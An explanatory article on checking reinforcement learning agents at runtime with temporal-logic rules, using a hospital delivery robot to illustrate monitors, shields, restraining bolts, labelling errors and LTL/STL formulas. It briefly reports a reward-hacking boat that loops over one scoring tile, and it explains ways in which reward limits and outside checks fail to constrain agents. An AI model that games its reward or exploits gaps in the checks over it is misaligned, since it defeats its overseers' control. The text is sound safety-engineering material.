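# Temporal constraints and preferences as specifications for checking reinforcement learning agents during execution

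## What is checked, and at which moment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Rules such as "never enter the corridor while someone is in it" or "deliver within six steps" are awkward to express as a score because they concern the order and timing of events. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, can express them exactly. A separate program can then check the agent's behaviour against these rules while the agent runs and, if it checks early enough, stop an offending action before it takes effect.

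### The learning loop

At each discrete time step t, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. The usual model of this loop is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

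A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The aim of learning is a policy with the highest expected return,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. It has to estimate them from experience, and so it must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

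### A delivery robot and its four rules

In this example, a hospital robot carries parcels from a depot, which has the only charger, to a ward. It can reach the ward through a corridor in 2 moves or by a detour in 5. The battery holds 10 units. It loses 1 at each step away from the charger, whether the robot moves or waits, and gains 1 at each step at the charger. The hospital sets four rules.

- H1 (hard): enter the corridor only if it is clear now and was clear at the previous step.
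- H2 (hard): the battery never reaches 0 away from the charger.
- S1 (soft): deliver within 6 steps of a request.
- S2 (soft): do not use the detour, which passes sleeping patients.

A hard constraint is a rule that the agent may not break for any gain in reward or preference. A soft preference is a rule that should hold, but that the agent may break at a stated penalty or rank. Both kinds of rule apply to a trace, which is the sequence of states and actions that the agent has produced, either so far or over a whole run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification by the set of traces it allows. If there are several rules, a trace must satisfy all of them. This definition is enough for H1 and H2, but it needs a supplement for S1 and S2, because a late delivery is acceptable but worse than a punctual one.

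For a self-driving car, Alshiekh and colleagues put lane-keeping, red lights and speed limits into the specification, and leave the passenger's preference for a quick or smooth ride to the learning algorithm. The hospital's soft rules fall between these two kinds because the staff can write them down in advance, as they can a speed limit, but the rules still allow trade-offs.

A "hard" rule is one the agent may not break, whatever it would gain by doing so. How sure anyone can be that the rule will hold is a separate question that depends on what they know about the environment.

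### Why reward gives no guarantee for a particular run

Suppose the designers give the robot a penalty of 1 for every step and 50 for a collision. The corridor has just cleared, and H1 requires the robot to wait one more step. Suppose also that the person who left turns back one time in 100, and that waiting a step removes the risk of a collision. The expected penalty is then 0.5 for entering at once and 1 for waiting. The policy with the highest expected return enters at once, breaks H1 every time this situation arises, and hits somebody in one case out of 100. If the designers raise the collision penalty to 150, the expected penalty for entering at once rises to 1.5, and waiting becomes the better choice. In a quieter hospital, where people turn back one time in 200, it falls to 0.75, and the robot does better by entering early again. For any finite collision penalty, the policy with the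 highest expected return will break H1 if the probability of a collision is low enough.

A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot penalise a breach of H1 unless the state includes the previous reading of the corridor. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must travel to a target and then return to its starting point. The right reward at a location along the way depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on, which the location alone does not determine. Policies can also need memory. For ordinary rewards in an MDP, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, but such a policy may not exist when the goal is to satisfy a temporal formula.

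Discounting causes another kind of mismatch, which Jothimurugan and colleagues show with a choice between two actions. The first reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a trap. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The second action is therefore better for the specification "eventually reach the goal". But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the expected discounted return is 4.5 for the first action and about 0.74 for the second. A learner that maximises return will choose the first. For some specifications over unlimited time, no discounted reward avoids this mismatch in every unknown MDP.

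The obstacle disappears when each run has a fixed number of steps. If the reward is 1 at the end of a run that satisfied the specification and 0 otherwise, a policy that maximises expected reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. Even so, if the highest achievable probability is 0.98, two runs in a hundred fail on average, and nothing in the reward would stop them.

Rewards also go wrong because people write them badly. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, by Alechina and Logan, describes a simulated boat that earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Its designers wanted it to sail round the course, but it learned to shuttle back and forth over a single tile. Even with a correct reward, an agent that learns by trial and error will try unsafe actions while it learns, which is tolerable in simulation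 but much less so on a hospital ward. Using a large neural network doesn't solve the problem either. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), describes deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks, as still vulnerable to occasional catastrophic failures without additional safeguards.

A popular fix is to use a constrained MDP, in which every state and action carries a safety cost separate from the reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such limits soft because they bound the expected cost, not the cost of each trajectory. With a cost of 1 per breach, no discounting and d = 0.1, a policy that breaks the rule once in every ten runs stays within the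 limit. Discounting loosens the limit further. At a discount factor of 0.99, a breach at step 300 counts for about 0.05, so a policy can meet the limit by delaying the breach.

### Reporting a breach, stopping an action, shaping what the agent learns

The same written rule can serve three purposes, and they differ in when they act and in what they can promise.

A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. It needs only the trace, not a model of the hospital. A monitor for H1 records every illegal entry to the corridor, which helps with alarms, logs and testing, but it reports the violation only after the robot has entered.

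A *shield* combines a monitor with a model of the environment, and blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. In one arrangement, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step and the agent picks from it. In the other, the agent picks any action and the shield replaces it with a safe one if necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues want a shield to work both during and after learning, and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour later on.

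The word "later" matters. Their example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened. Similarly, suppose the robot stands at the ward with 4 units of charge and the corridor is occupied. No rule has been broken yet, so a monitor for H2 reports nothing. But the detour takes 5 moves, so the battery would run out on the way, and waiting for the corridor to clear uses charge too. If people keep using the corridor, the robot cannot get home without breaking a hard rule. A shield that accounted for this possibility would have acted earlier, for instance when the robot set out through the corridor with only 6 units. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that most runtime verification looks at the trace alone, and that for a learning system, a correction made only when the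 trace is about to violate the rule may come too late.

A shield looks ahead using a model of the environment, and the strength of its guarantee depends on that model. According to Goodall and colleagues, exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics supports hard or probabilistic guarantees, while a cautious simplification that covers everything the real environment might do supports worst-case guarantees. Known probabilities give a definite figure for the risk, and a model learned from data gives only high confidence or an empirical calibration. Worst-case guarantees are not always possible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) discusses a delivery drone that cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough. The shield therefore permits an action when the risk stays below a chosen threshold. In every case, a shield offers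 no protection against hazards missing from its model.

The remaining use turns the rule into *reward or penalty*, so that the agent learns to follow it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a restraining bolt that works this way. Its example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt requires the robot to serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt observes people's ages and what they have received, which the robot does not. It gives the robot extra reward when the trace satisfies the formula, and continually updates it on how far the formula has progressed. In simulation, the robot converged on a compliant policy after about a minute.

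The bolt needs no model of the world or of the agent's workings, which is an advantage over a shield when no such model is available. However, De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent will comply during training, or that it will comply strictly afterward.

H1 and H2 therefore belong in a shield, if a usable model is available, while S1 and S2 suit reward, or a ranking among the actions that the shield permits. Putting all four into the shield would be a mistake. Suppose the robot is at the ward with 6 units, the corridor stays busy, and the detour is its only sure way back to the charger. A shield that enforced S2 as strictly as H2 would block the detour and let the robot run out of charge, in effect putting patients' sleep above a hard constraint.

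### Origins

The logical side is older. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal reasoning as a way to verify both sequential and parallel programs. Such verification tries to establish that a program is correct before it runs. Runtime verification, named after a 2001 workshop, instead checks the executions of a running system. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu did early work on it at NASA's Ames Research Center. Shields began as attachments that enforce safety rules on a system while it operates. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI paper. Restraining bolts followed a year later, named after the devices that restrict droids in *Star Wars*. Research on shields is still active, including for environments whose probabilities are unknown beforehand, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement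 Learning* (2026).

### What each rule concerns

The four rules draw on different facts, and a verdict on each falls due at a different moment.

| Rule | The agent | The surroundings | The proposed action | When the verdict falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | – | Corridor clear now and at the previous step | Entering the corridor | At the moment of entry |
| H2 | Charge and position | – | – | At every step |
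| S1 | Whether it has delivered the parcel | When the request arrived | – | On delivery, or once 6 steps have passed |
| S2 | – | – | Taking the detour | At the first move onto the detour |

The table lists the information needed to decide whether a rule has been broken, but preventing a breach can require more information. For example, H2 mentions only the robot, but a shield for H2 must also account for who might occupy the corridor on the way home and how each proposed action would affect the robot's charge.

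H1 applies only when the robot enters the corridor. If a visitor steps in while the robot is halfway along, the robot has not broken H1, and the rule does not require it to stop or turn round. A hospital that wants the robot to do either must add another rule.

The outcome of S1 can be settled before the verdict is due. Suppose a request arrives while the robot is ready at the depot. The robot can wait up to 4 steps and still deliver in time if it takes the corridor, but only 1 step if it takes the detour. After 5 steps of waiting, it can't meet the deadline by either route. A monitor that reads only the trace will still report S1 as undecided until the sixth step has passed, because it has no information about route lengths.

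## Deciding what the check observes

H1 mentions a corridor, a person and an entry, but the robot's computer has only camera images, a battery reading and motor commands. A labelling function takes the raw data for one step and returns the propositions (statements such as "a person is in the corridor") that are true at that step. The function may be as simple as a threshold on the battery reading or as complicated as an image classifier or a language model. The check uses only these labels, so a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict even if the rule is carefully written.

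### State alone, or state and action

In its usual form, the labelling function takes only the state:

L : S → 2^AP,

where AP is the set of propositions that the rules use and 2^AP is the set of all its subsets. Goodall and colleagues illustrate this with a small Pac-Man game in which AP contains "ghost" and "food". The label of a state includes "ghost" when Pac-Man and the ghost are in the same position.

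This form suits rules about where things are, but H1 is about an action. If labels depend on the state alone, the check can detect an entry only once the robot is inside the corridor, which is one step too late. Designers can store the last action in the state. De Giacomo and colleagues do this for a toy robot that visits coloured cells and beeps, using a feature that records that it has just beeped. Such a feature is enough for a reward or a log, but it becomes true only after the action.

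If the check must stop an action before the agent executes it, the labelling function can take the proposed action as input along with the state, L : S × A → 2^AP. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, defines a condition as a function of the perceived environment, the agent's own state and the proposed action. In its grid world example, "the agent is near water" depends only on perception, while "the agent moves forward when facing water" also depends on the proposed action.

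Suppose that at step 7 the robot is at the depot, a person is in the corridor and the agent proposes to wait. The label is {at charger, person}. At step 8 the person has gone and the agent proposes to enter, so the label is {at charger, enter}. H1 forbids the entry because "person" was true at step 7. The label for step 8 doesn't show this, so the monitor has to store it from the previous step.

### Four kinds of proposition

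| Kind | Examples for the robot | Available before the action runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent state | Battery at 0; at the charger; carrying a parcel | Yes |
| Environment state | Person in the corridor; request open | Yes, as of the latest reading |
| Proposed action | Enter the corridor; take the detour | Yes |
| Outcome | Parcel delivered; battery at 0 after the move | No, only as a prediction |

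H1 depends only on the environment state and the proposed action, so the check can decide it without predicting anything. To prevent a breach of H2, the check also needs the charge after the move, which is an outcome. "Delivered" also describes an outcome. If the labelling function marked the parcel as delivered when the agent proposed to hand it over, the check would count S1 as met even if nobody at the ward took the parcel.

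Readings of the environment also go out of date. If the camera supplies one image per step, "clear now" means "clear in the latest image", and someone may have stepped in since. A rule can require the conditions that make labels reliable. In the grid world of Mallozzi and colleagues, the agent cannot see hazards in a dark room, so one monitor requires the light to be on before the agent enters. The hospital could similarly have the labelling function return "person" whenever the camera has not supplied a new image.

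### Features the agent never sees

The check may use sensors that the agent lacks, because the agent's observations may leave out facts needed to judge what happens in the world. De Giacomo and colleagues give an example from the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The rule requires the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The agent observes the paddle and the ball, but only the restraining bolt observes which bricks remain. The hospital could similarly base H1 on a ceiling camera whose images never reach the robot's policy.

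The agent still needs some information in order to learn. Without it, the same observation would sometimes lead to a successful entry and sometimes to a refusal, for no reason the agent could detect. The restraining bolt therefore sends progress updates, which give the current state of an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the formula, without revealing the hidden features. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton state.

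The proof leaves the current hidden features out of the transition probabilities, which is justified only if those features don't help predict the next step. The ceiling camera might show that a person is about to leave by the far door, while the automaton for H1 records only that the corridor is occupied. An agent that saw the images could time its trips better, but the check on H1 would work equally well whether or not the agent saw them.

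### Three places to attach the check

Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describes three points at which a model of the rules can intervene.

The earliest point is between the environment and the agent. A function f : S → S edits the observation before the agent receives it, changing as little as possible while meeting the constraints. For example, the robot's map could show a wall across the corridor whenever H1 forbids entry. This requires control of the agent's input and a model of which features lead it to unsafe choices. Large edits are risky because the agent then chooses an action for a situation it is not in. The edit also does not block any action, so an agent that has not yet learned to avoid walls may still drive into the corridor.

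The check can also act after the agent has chosen an action. A function f : S × A → A takes the latest state and the chosen action, and returns the action to execute. If the agent chooses to enter too early, the function returns "wait". This requires a rule for choosing the replacement, which may be a fixed default or the acceptable action closest to the original. Neither this method nor editing observations requires access to the agent's internals.

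The third point is inside the agent. A function f : S → ℝⁿ gives each of the n actions a score, and the program multiplies the network's outputs by these scores before the agent selects an action. In the simplest case, a score of 0 rules an action out and a score of 1 leaves its output unchanged. This method requires access to the agent's internals, which the robot's supplier may not grant.

When an outside check overrules the agent, the agent gets no signal that this has happened. Suppose it proposes "enter", the check substitutes "wait", and the agent receives the usual penalty of 1 for the step. The learning algorithm attributes the penalty and the unchanged position to "enter". The agent therefore learns that entering at such moments has the same result as waiting, and training does not discourage it from proposing "enter" again. If someone later removes the check, the robot may drive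 straight in. Masking inside the agent avoids this mismatch because the robot carries out the action the agent selects.

Spieker compared the three methods with an unguided agent on two simulated tasks. The first was a card game for one player, who lays 98 cards on two rising and two falling piles. With 8 cards in hand and 4 piles, there are 32 possible actions, many of them illegal. Training lasted 50 million frames, and Spieker repeated it 10 times. Masking did best from the start, followed by replacing illegal actions, then editing observations, and finally the unguided agent. Editing could hide a card only if it fitted on none of the four piles, which was rare. Most cards were legal on some piles and illegal on others, and editing the hand cannot show the agent which piles are legal for each card.

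In the second task, an agent had 8,192 steps to collect 16 different items in a 32 × 32 grid and then find the exit. Picking up a duplicate lost the agent 1 point and ended the episode. Editing observations so that duplicates looked like walls did best in the end, although masking improved faster at first. The mask took effect only when the agent stood directly in front of a duplicate, so the agent could still waste time travelling to one. On average, the guided agents scored about as high as the best runs of the unguided agent.

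The best method depended on the task, and a rule about actions, such as H1, is closer to the card game. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of the attachment point, because the guidance included more than the rules. In the card game, the replacement was always the legal move with the smallest gap between card and pile, which is a sensible strategy in itself. In the grid world, the mask forced the agent to pick up any new item in front of it.

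### When a label is wrong

Mallozzi and colleagues trained agents in 150 random grid worlds, ten times with monitors and ten times without. In the runs where learning converged, the unmonitored agents averaged between about 2,700 and 8,300 catastrophes per run, depending on grid size, while the monitored agents had none. This result depends on the researchers' stated assumption that perception is perfect.

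Suppose instead that the hospital's detector misses a person 2% of the time. H1 requires two clear readings in a row. If someone stands in the corridor throughout, the robot enters only if the detector misses that person twice. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. But if the person is behind a linen trolley, the detector is likely to miss them both times. With fully correlated errors, the probability is 2%, which is 50 times higher. In general, for an error rate p and a correlation ρ between the two errors, the probability of two errors is

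p² + ρp(1 − p).

False alarms have the opposite pattern. Suppose the detector reports a person in an empty corridor 5% of the time. A single false alarm blocks entry, so if errors are independent, the robot waits needlessly with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If errors are fully correlated, the probability falls to 5%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
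| Person present at both steps, missed twice | 0.04% | 1.02% | 2% |
| Corridor empty, at least one false alarm | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |

The second reading helps only if the person was there at both steps. If someone has just stepped in, the previous "clear" reading was correct, and a single miss lets the robot enter. The risk is then 2% even if the errors are independent.

The 2% is an estimate. If the detector missed 2 people in 100 test images, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, the probability of two independent misses is 0.49%, about 12 times the original figure.

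Labels can also go wrong on the way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, model four kinds of distortion: repetition of a reading ("stutter"), loss, a swap of two neighbouring readings, and corruption, in which one reading replaces another. They give a logic for working out which properties are immune to which distortions. For H1, suppose the true readings are clear, occupied, clear, and the agent now proposes to enter. If the middle reading is lost, the monitor receives clear, clear and allows an illegal entry. Repeating the last reading or swapping the first two has the same effect. S2 is more robust because it depends only on whether a detour occurs at all. Repetition and reordering cannot change its verdict, although loss can. Numbering the readings by step would let the monitor for H1 detect repeats, gaps and swaps,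 but not corrupted readings.

### Checks that allow for uncertain labels

Two recent methods start with a shield designed for perfect labels and extend it to handle perception errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) replace the single state estimate with a set of possible states. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled calibration data to choose how large the sets must be for the true state to fall inside with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. If the set for the corridor contains both "empty" and "occupied", the robot waits.

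The 95% is an average over all situations, so the detector could still fail much more often in poor light. It also holds only if the calibration data and the data in use are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of situations. A shield changes that mix by changing where the agent goes. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave a guarantee for the shielded system in operation to future work. They tested the method on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft and followed a taxiway centre line. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% produced larger sets and fewer failures, but the robot was more often stuck with no permitted action.

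*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates how often the detector gives each reading in each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the agent visits a state, so they remain valid when the policy changes. Because the data are finite, the method uses an interval for each rate and keeps a range of probabilities for the true state. It allows an action only if the probability that the perfect-label shield would allow it is at least a threshold β across the whole range.

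Their worked example has two states, which can stand for an empty and an occupied corridor. Suppose nobody enters or leaves between steps and the probability b that the corridor is empty lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" with a probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 if the corridor is empty, and w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is occupied. After a "clear" reading, Bayes' rule gives

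P(empty) = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

The lowest value is 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.54 and the highest is 0.54/0.62 ≈ 0.87. The shield blocks entry because the lowest value is below the threshold β = 0.6.

With a chosen confidence over the training data, the method guarantees that the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. Here γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the perfect-label shield keeps the system safe for one step. The bound falls quickly as H grows. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, it is 0.36. In a taxiing benchmark with these values, 66% of runs avoided failure.

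Scarbro and Mangal compared the two methods on the simulated perception data from the 2025 study, using the setting that gave each method the fewest failures. The conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval method failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. Neither result would be acceptable in a hospital. The interval method was also too slow for the two largest of the four benchmarks, which have 82 and 344 states.

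The interval guarantee assumes that the system's dynamics are known and that the true error rates lie within the intervals at every step. The second assumption fails when the person is behind the trolley, because after one miss the probability of another is close to 1, far outside any interval around 2%. To cover this case, the designers would have to include the trolley in the state and measure the detector's error rate separately when the trolley is present.

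In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) build a monitor that predicts from images by what margin a rule about the past holds or fails, with a statistical bound on the error. A single conformal calibration covers every rule built from a fixed set of temporal parts, so the hospital could switch to another rule built from those parts without recalibrating. On a benchmark with pedestrians at a crossroads, predicting only the current quantities and reconstructing the history from them gave tighter bounds over short periods, while predicting the temporal parts directly gave bounds up to 4 times tighter over long periods.

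In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor and Kapoor (2026) argue that the learned modules that turn images into propositions are often brittle and fail to match the intended meaning. Their logic works directly on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images. A rule can require the current view to resemble a target image, or to stay away from a region of the embedding space. In robotic manipulation tasks, the monitors agreed closely with the true outcomes. The drawback for the hospital is that staff would find a distance between two lists of numbers much harder to read and dispute than "a person is in the corridor".

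## Writing constraints over time and turning them into monitors

Labelling turns a run into a sequence of sets of propositions, one set per step. A temporal formula is a condition on such a sequence. These formulas can be written in several languages, and each of the robot's four rules suits a different one because S2 is a plain prohibition, S1 has a deadline, H1 depends on an earlier reading, and H2 concerns a measured quantity.

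The formulas below use six propositions. *Request* is true at the step when a request arrives, and *delivered* is true at the step when the ward takes the parcel. *Enter* is true when the agent proposes to enter the corridor, and *detour* is true when it proposes to start the detour. *Clear* is true when the latest reading shows nobody in the corridor, and *charger* is true when the robot is at the charger. The variable b is the battery charge.

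### Linear temporal logic and S2

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977, describes infinite traces. Its grammar is short:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is therefore "true", a proposition p, or something built from smaller formulas with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "next" (X) and "until" (U). "And" (∧) and "implies" (→) are abbreviations that use ¬ and ∨. The temporal parts have the following meaning at step i of a trace:

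- p holds at i if p is in the label for step i.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to k − 1.

"Eventually φ", or F φ, is short for true U φ. "Always φ", or G φ, is short for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. S2 then becomes

G ¬detour.

The order of the operators matters. Suppose the robot is at the charger every second step, forever. The trace satisfies G F charger, because there is always another visit to come, but not F G charger, which requires the robot to arrive at some point and never leave. The formula a U b requires a to be true at every step until b is true, so it is false if a is true at step 0, neither is true at step 1, and b is true from step 2 on.

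### Finite traces and S1

A delivery shift ends, so its trace is finite. LTLf keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets formulas over finite traces. The main difference is at the last step, where X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. A second operator, "weak next" (N φ), is true at the last step and has the same value as X φ at every other step.

For the deadline in S1, it helps to define "within k steps":

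F≤0 φ = φ, and F≤k φ = φ ∨ X F≤k−1 φ.

S1 is then

G (request → F≤6 delivered).

Suppose the shift ends at step 20 while a request from step 17 is still open. The robot has broken S1 if the definition uses X, but not if it uses N, because the run ended before the deadline. The hospital has to choose between them, and X is better if the parcel stays at the depot when the robot goes off duty.

Some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F charger requires the robot to keep returning to the charger forever, but on a finite trace it only requires the robot to be there at the last step, and so does F G charger. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, warn that LTLf is less expressive than it may appear. For example, no LTLf formula can require p at every even-numbered step while leaving the odd steps free. They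 propose an extension, linear dynamic logic, that is more expressive and requires essentially no extra computation.

### Past-time LTL and H1

H1 is a permission that depends on history. Past-time LTL has operators that look backward. "Previously φ", or Y φ, holds at step i if i > 0 and φ held at i − 1. "φ since ψ" holds if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after it. With Y, H1 follows its English wording closely:

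G (enter → (clear ∧ Y clear)).

At step 0, Y clear is false because no earlier reading exists, so the robot may not enter on its first step. The hospital gets this cautious behavior without writing anything extra.

With future operators alone, the designer has to turn the rule round and forbid entry after every occupied reading:

¬enter ∧ G (enter → clear) ∧ G (¬clear → N ¬enter).

The first part covers step 0. The last part needs the weak next because with X, any shift that ended with someone in the corridor would count as a breach. The two versions allow the same traces, but staff will find the first version much easier to check.

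Past-time and future-time formulas can express the same properties, but past-time formulas can be exponentially shorter. For example, "enter only if someone has scanned a badge at some point" needs only one past-time operator. The future-time version is ¬(¬scanned U (enter ∧ ¬scanned)), which is harder to read.

### Signal temporal logic and H2

H2 concerns the battery charge. LTL could detect a breach if the charge were reduced to a proposition such as "battery at 0", but this would discard how close the robot came to running out. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measured values. Its basic statements compare a function of the measurements with 0, and its temporal operators have explicit time windows. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) defines the operators as follows. F[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at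 least once between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds throughout that interval. φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ becomes true within the interval and φ holds from t until then.

The charge comes in whole units, so "not 0" is the same as "at least 1". For a shift of length T, H2 is

G[0,T] (charger ∨ b ≥ 1).

STL also suits real-time deadlines because a window set in seconds keeps its length when the step length changes. LTL counts steps, so shortening the robot's step from 10 seconds to 5 cuts the deadline in S1 from 60 seconds to 30. Yüksel and colleagues also use the *horizon* of a formula, the number of future samples needed to determine its truth value. If one sample arrives per step, F[0,6] delivered has horizon 6, and G[0,20] (request → F[0,6] delivered) has horizon 26, because a request could arrive at step 20 and be met as late as step 26.

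### The robustness value

An STL formula has a truth value and also a *robustness value* ρ, a number for the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula. The standard definition works upward from the smallest parts:

- ρ(f(x) ≥ 0) = f(x), so b ≥ 1 has the value b − 1.
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of the two values, and ρ(φ ∨ ψ) the larger.
- ρ(G[a,b] φ) is the minimum of ρ(φ) over the window, and ρ(F[a,b] φ) the maximum.

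For "φ until ψ", each time t′ in the window has a value, which is the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) up to t′. The robustness of the formula is the largest of these values. If the robustness is positive, the trace satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the trace violates it. A robustness of exactly 0 can mean either, because ≥ and > have the same margin there.

A true-or-false proposition such as *charger* has no natural margin, so it is commonly assigned +∞ when true and −∞ when false. In H2, the value at each step is then b − 1 when the robot is away from the charger and +∞ when it is at the charger.

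Suppose the robot goes out through the corridor, then finds it busy and returns by the detour. The table compares starting at 10 units with starting at 6.

| Time | Place | Charge, starting at 10 | Value | Charge, starting at 6 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Charger | 10 | +∞ | 6 | +∞ |
| 1 | Corridor | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Ward | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Detour | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Detour | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
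| 5 | Detour | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Detour | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The first robot reaches the charger at time 7, and its robustness value for the trip is the minimum, 3. It could have waited three more steps at the ward and still satisfied H2. The second robot has a robustness value of −1 and stops one move short of home.

The minimum reflects only the worst moment, so a trip that dips to 4 units once gets the same value as one that stays there for an hour. The value also depends on the unit of measurement. If the battery reported percentages, the same trips would have margins ten times as large, which matters when a formula compares charge with another quantity, such as distance in metres.

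### The four rules as formulas

| Rule | Formula | Language | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | G (enter → (clear ∧ Y clear)) | Past-time LTL | Permission depends on history |
| H2 | G[0,T] (charger ∨ b ≥ 1) | STL | Measured quantity, margin useful |
| S1 | G (request → F≤6 delivered) | LTLf, or STL for a deadline in seconds | Task that ends, with a deadline |
| S2 | G ¬detour | LTL | Plain prohibition |

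Nothing in the formulas marks H1 and H2 as hard or S1 and S2 as soft. The hospital has to record that separately.

### Safety, liveness and deadlines

A monitor can check only a finite part of a run, so its usefulness depends on whether a finite part can prove a breach. A finite trace is a *bad prefix* for a rule if no continuation can satisfy the rule. A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any breach shows after finitely many steps. S2 is a safety property, and any finite trace in which the robot has set off on the detour is a bad prefix for it.

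A *liveness property* is one that any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. Informally, it requires that something good eventually happens. An example is "every request eventually leads to a delivery", or G (request → F delivered). Even if a parcel has sat in the depot for three weeks, the robot could still deliver it tomorrow, so no monitor can report a breach.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. Goodall and colleagues split the task in their Pac-Man game, G ¬ghost ∧ F food, into a safety part, G ¬ghost, and a liveness part, F food. A monitor can detect a collision with the ghost but not a failure to find food.

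A deadline turns the liveness rule about deliveries into a safety property. F delivered depends on an unlimited number of future steps, whereas F≤6 delivered is a finite list of alternatives (delivered now, one step from now, and so on up to six), so it depends on only seven labels. If all seven lack *delivered*, no continuation can make the trace satisfy the formula. However, the hospital has to choose the number of steps, and a delivery after seven steps now counts as a breach.

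On finite traces, a monitor can report that an "eventually" property has failed, but only when the run is over. A monitor for `F delivered` over a shift could therefore report a failure at the last step, when nobody can act on it.

A simple way to ensure that a formula is a safety property is to write it in the grammar that Goodall and colleagues give. The grammar allows propositions and their negations, ∧, ∨, X and G, but not F or U. It also excludes negation of larger formulas, because ¬G ¬φ is equivalent to F φ. S2 already fits this grammar, and S1 does once its deadline is written out with X.

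### Satisfied, violated, undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a finite trace u and an LTL formula φ:

- *satisfied*, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *violated*, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *undecided*, otherwise.

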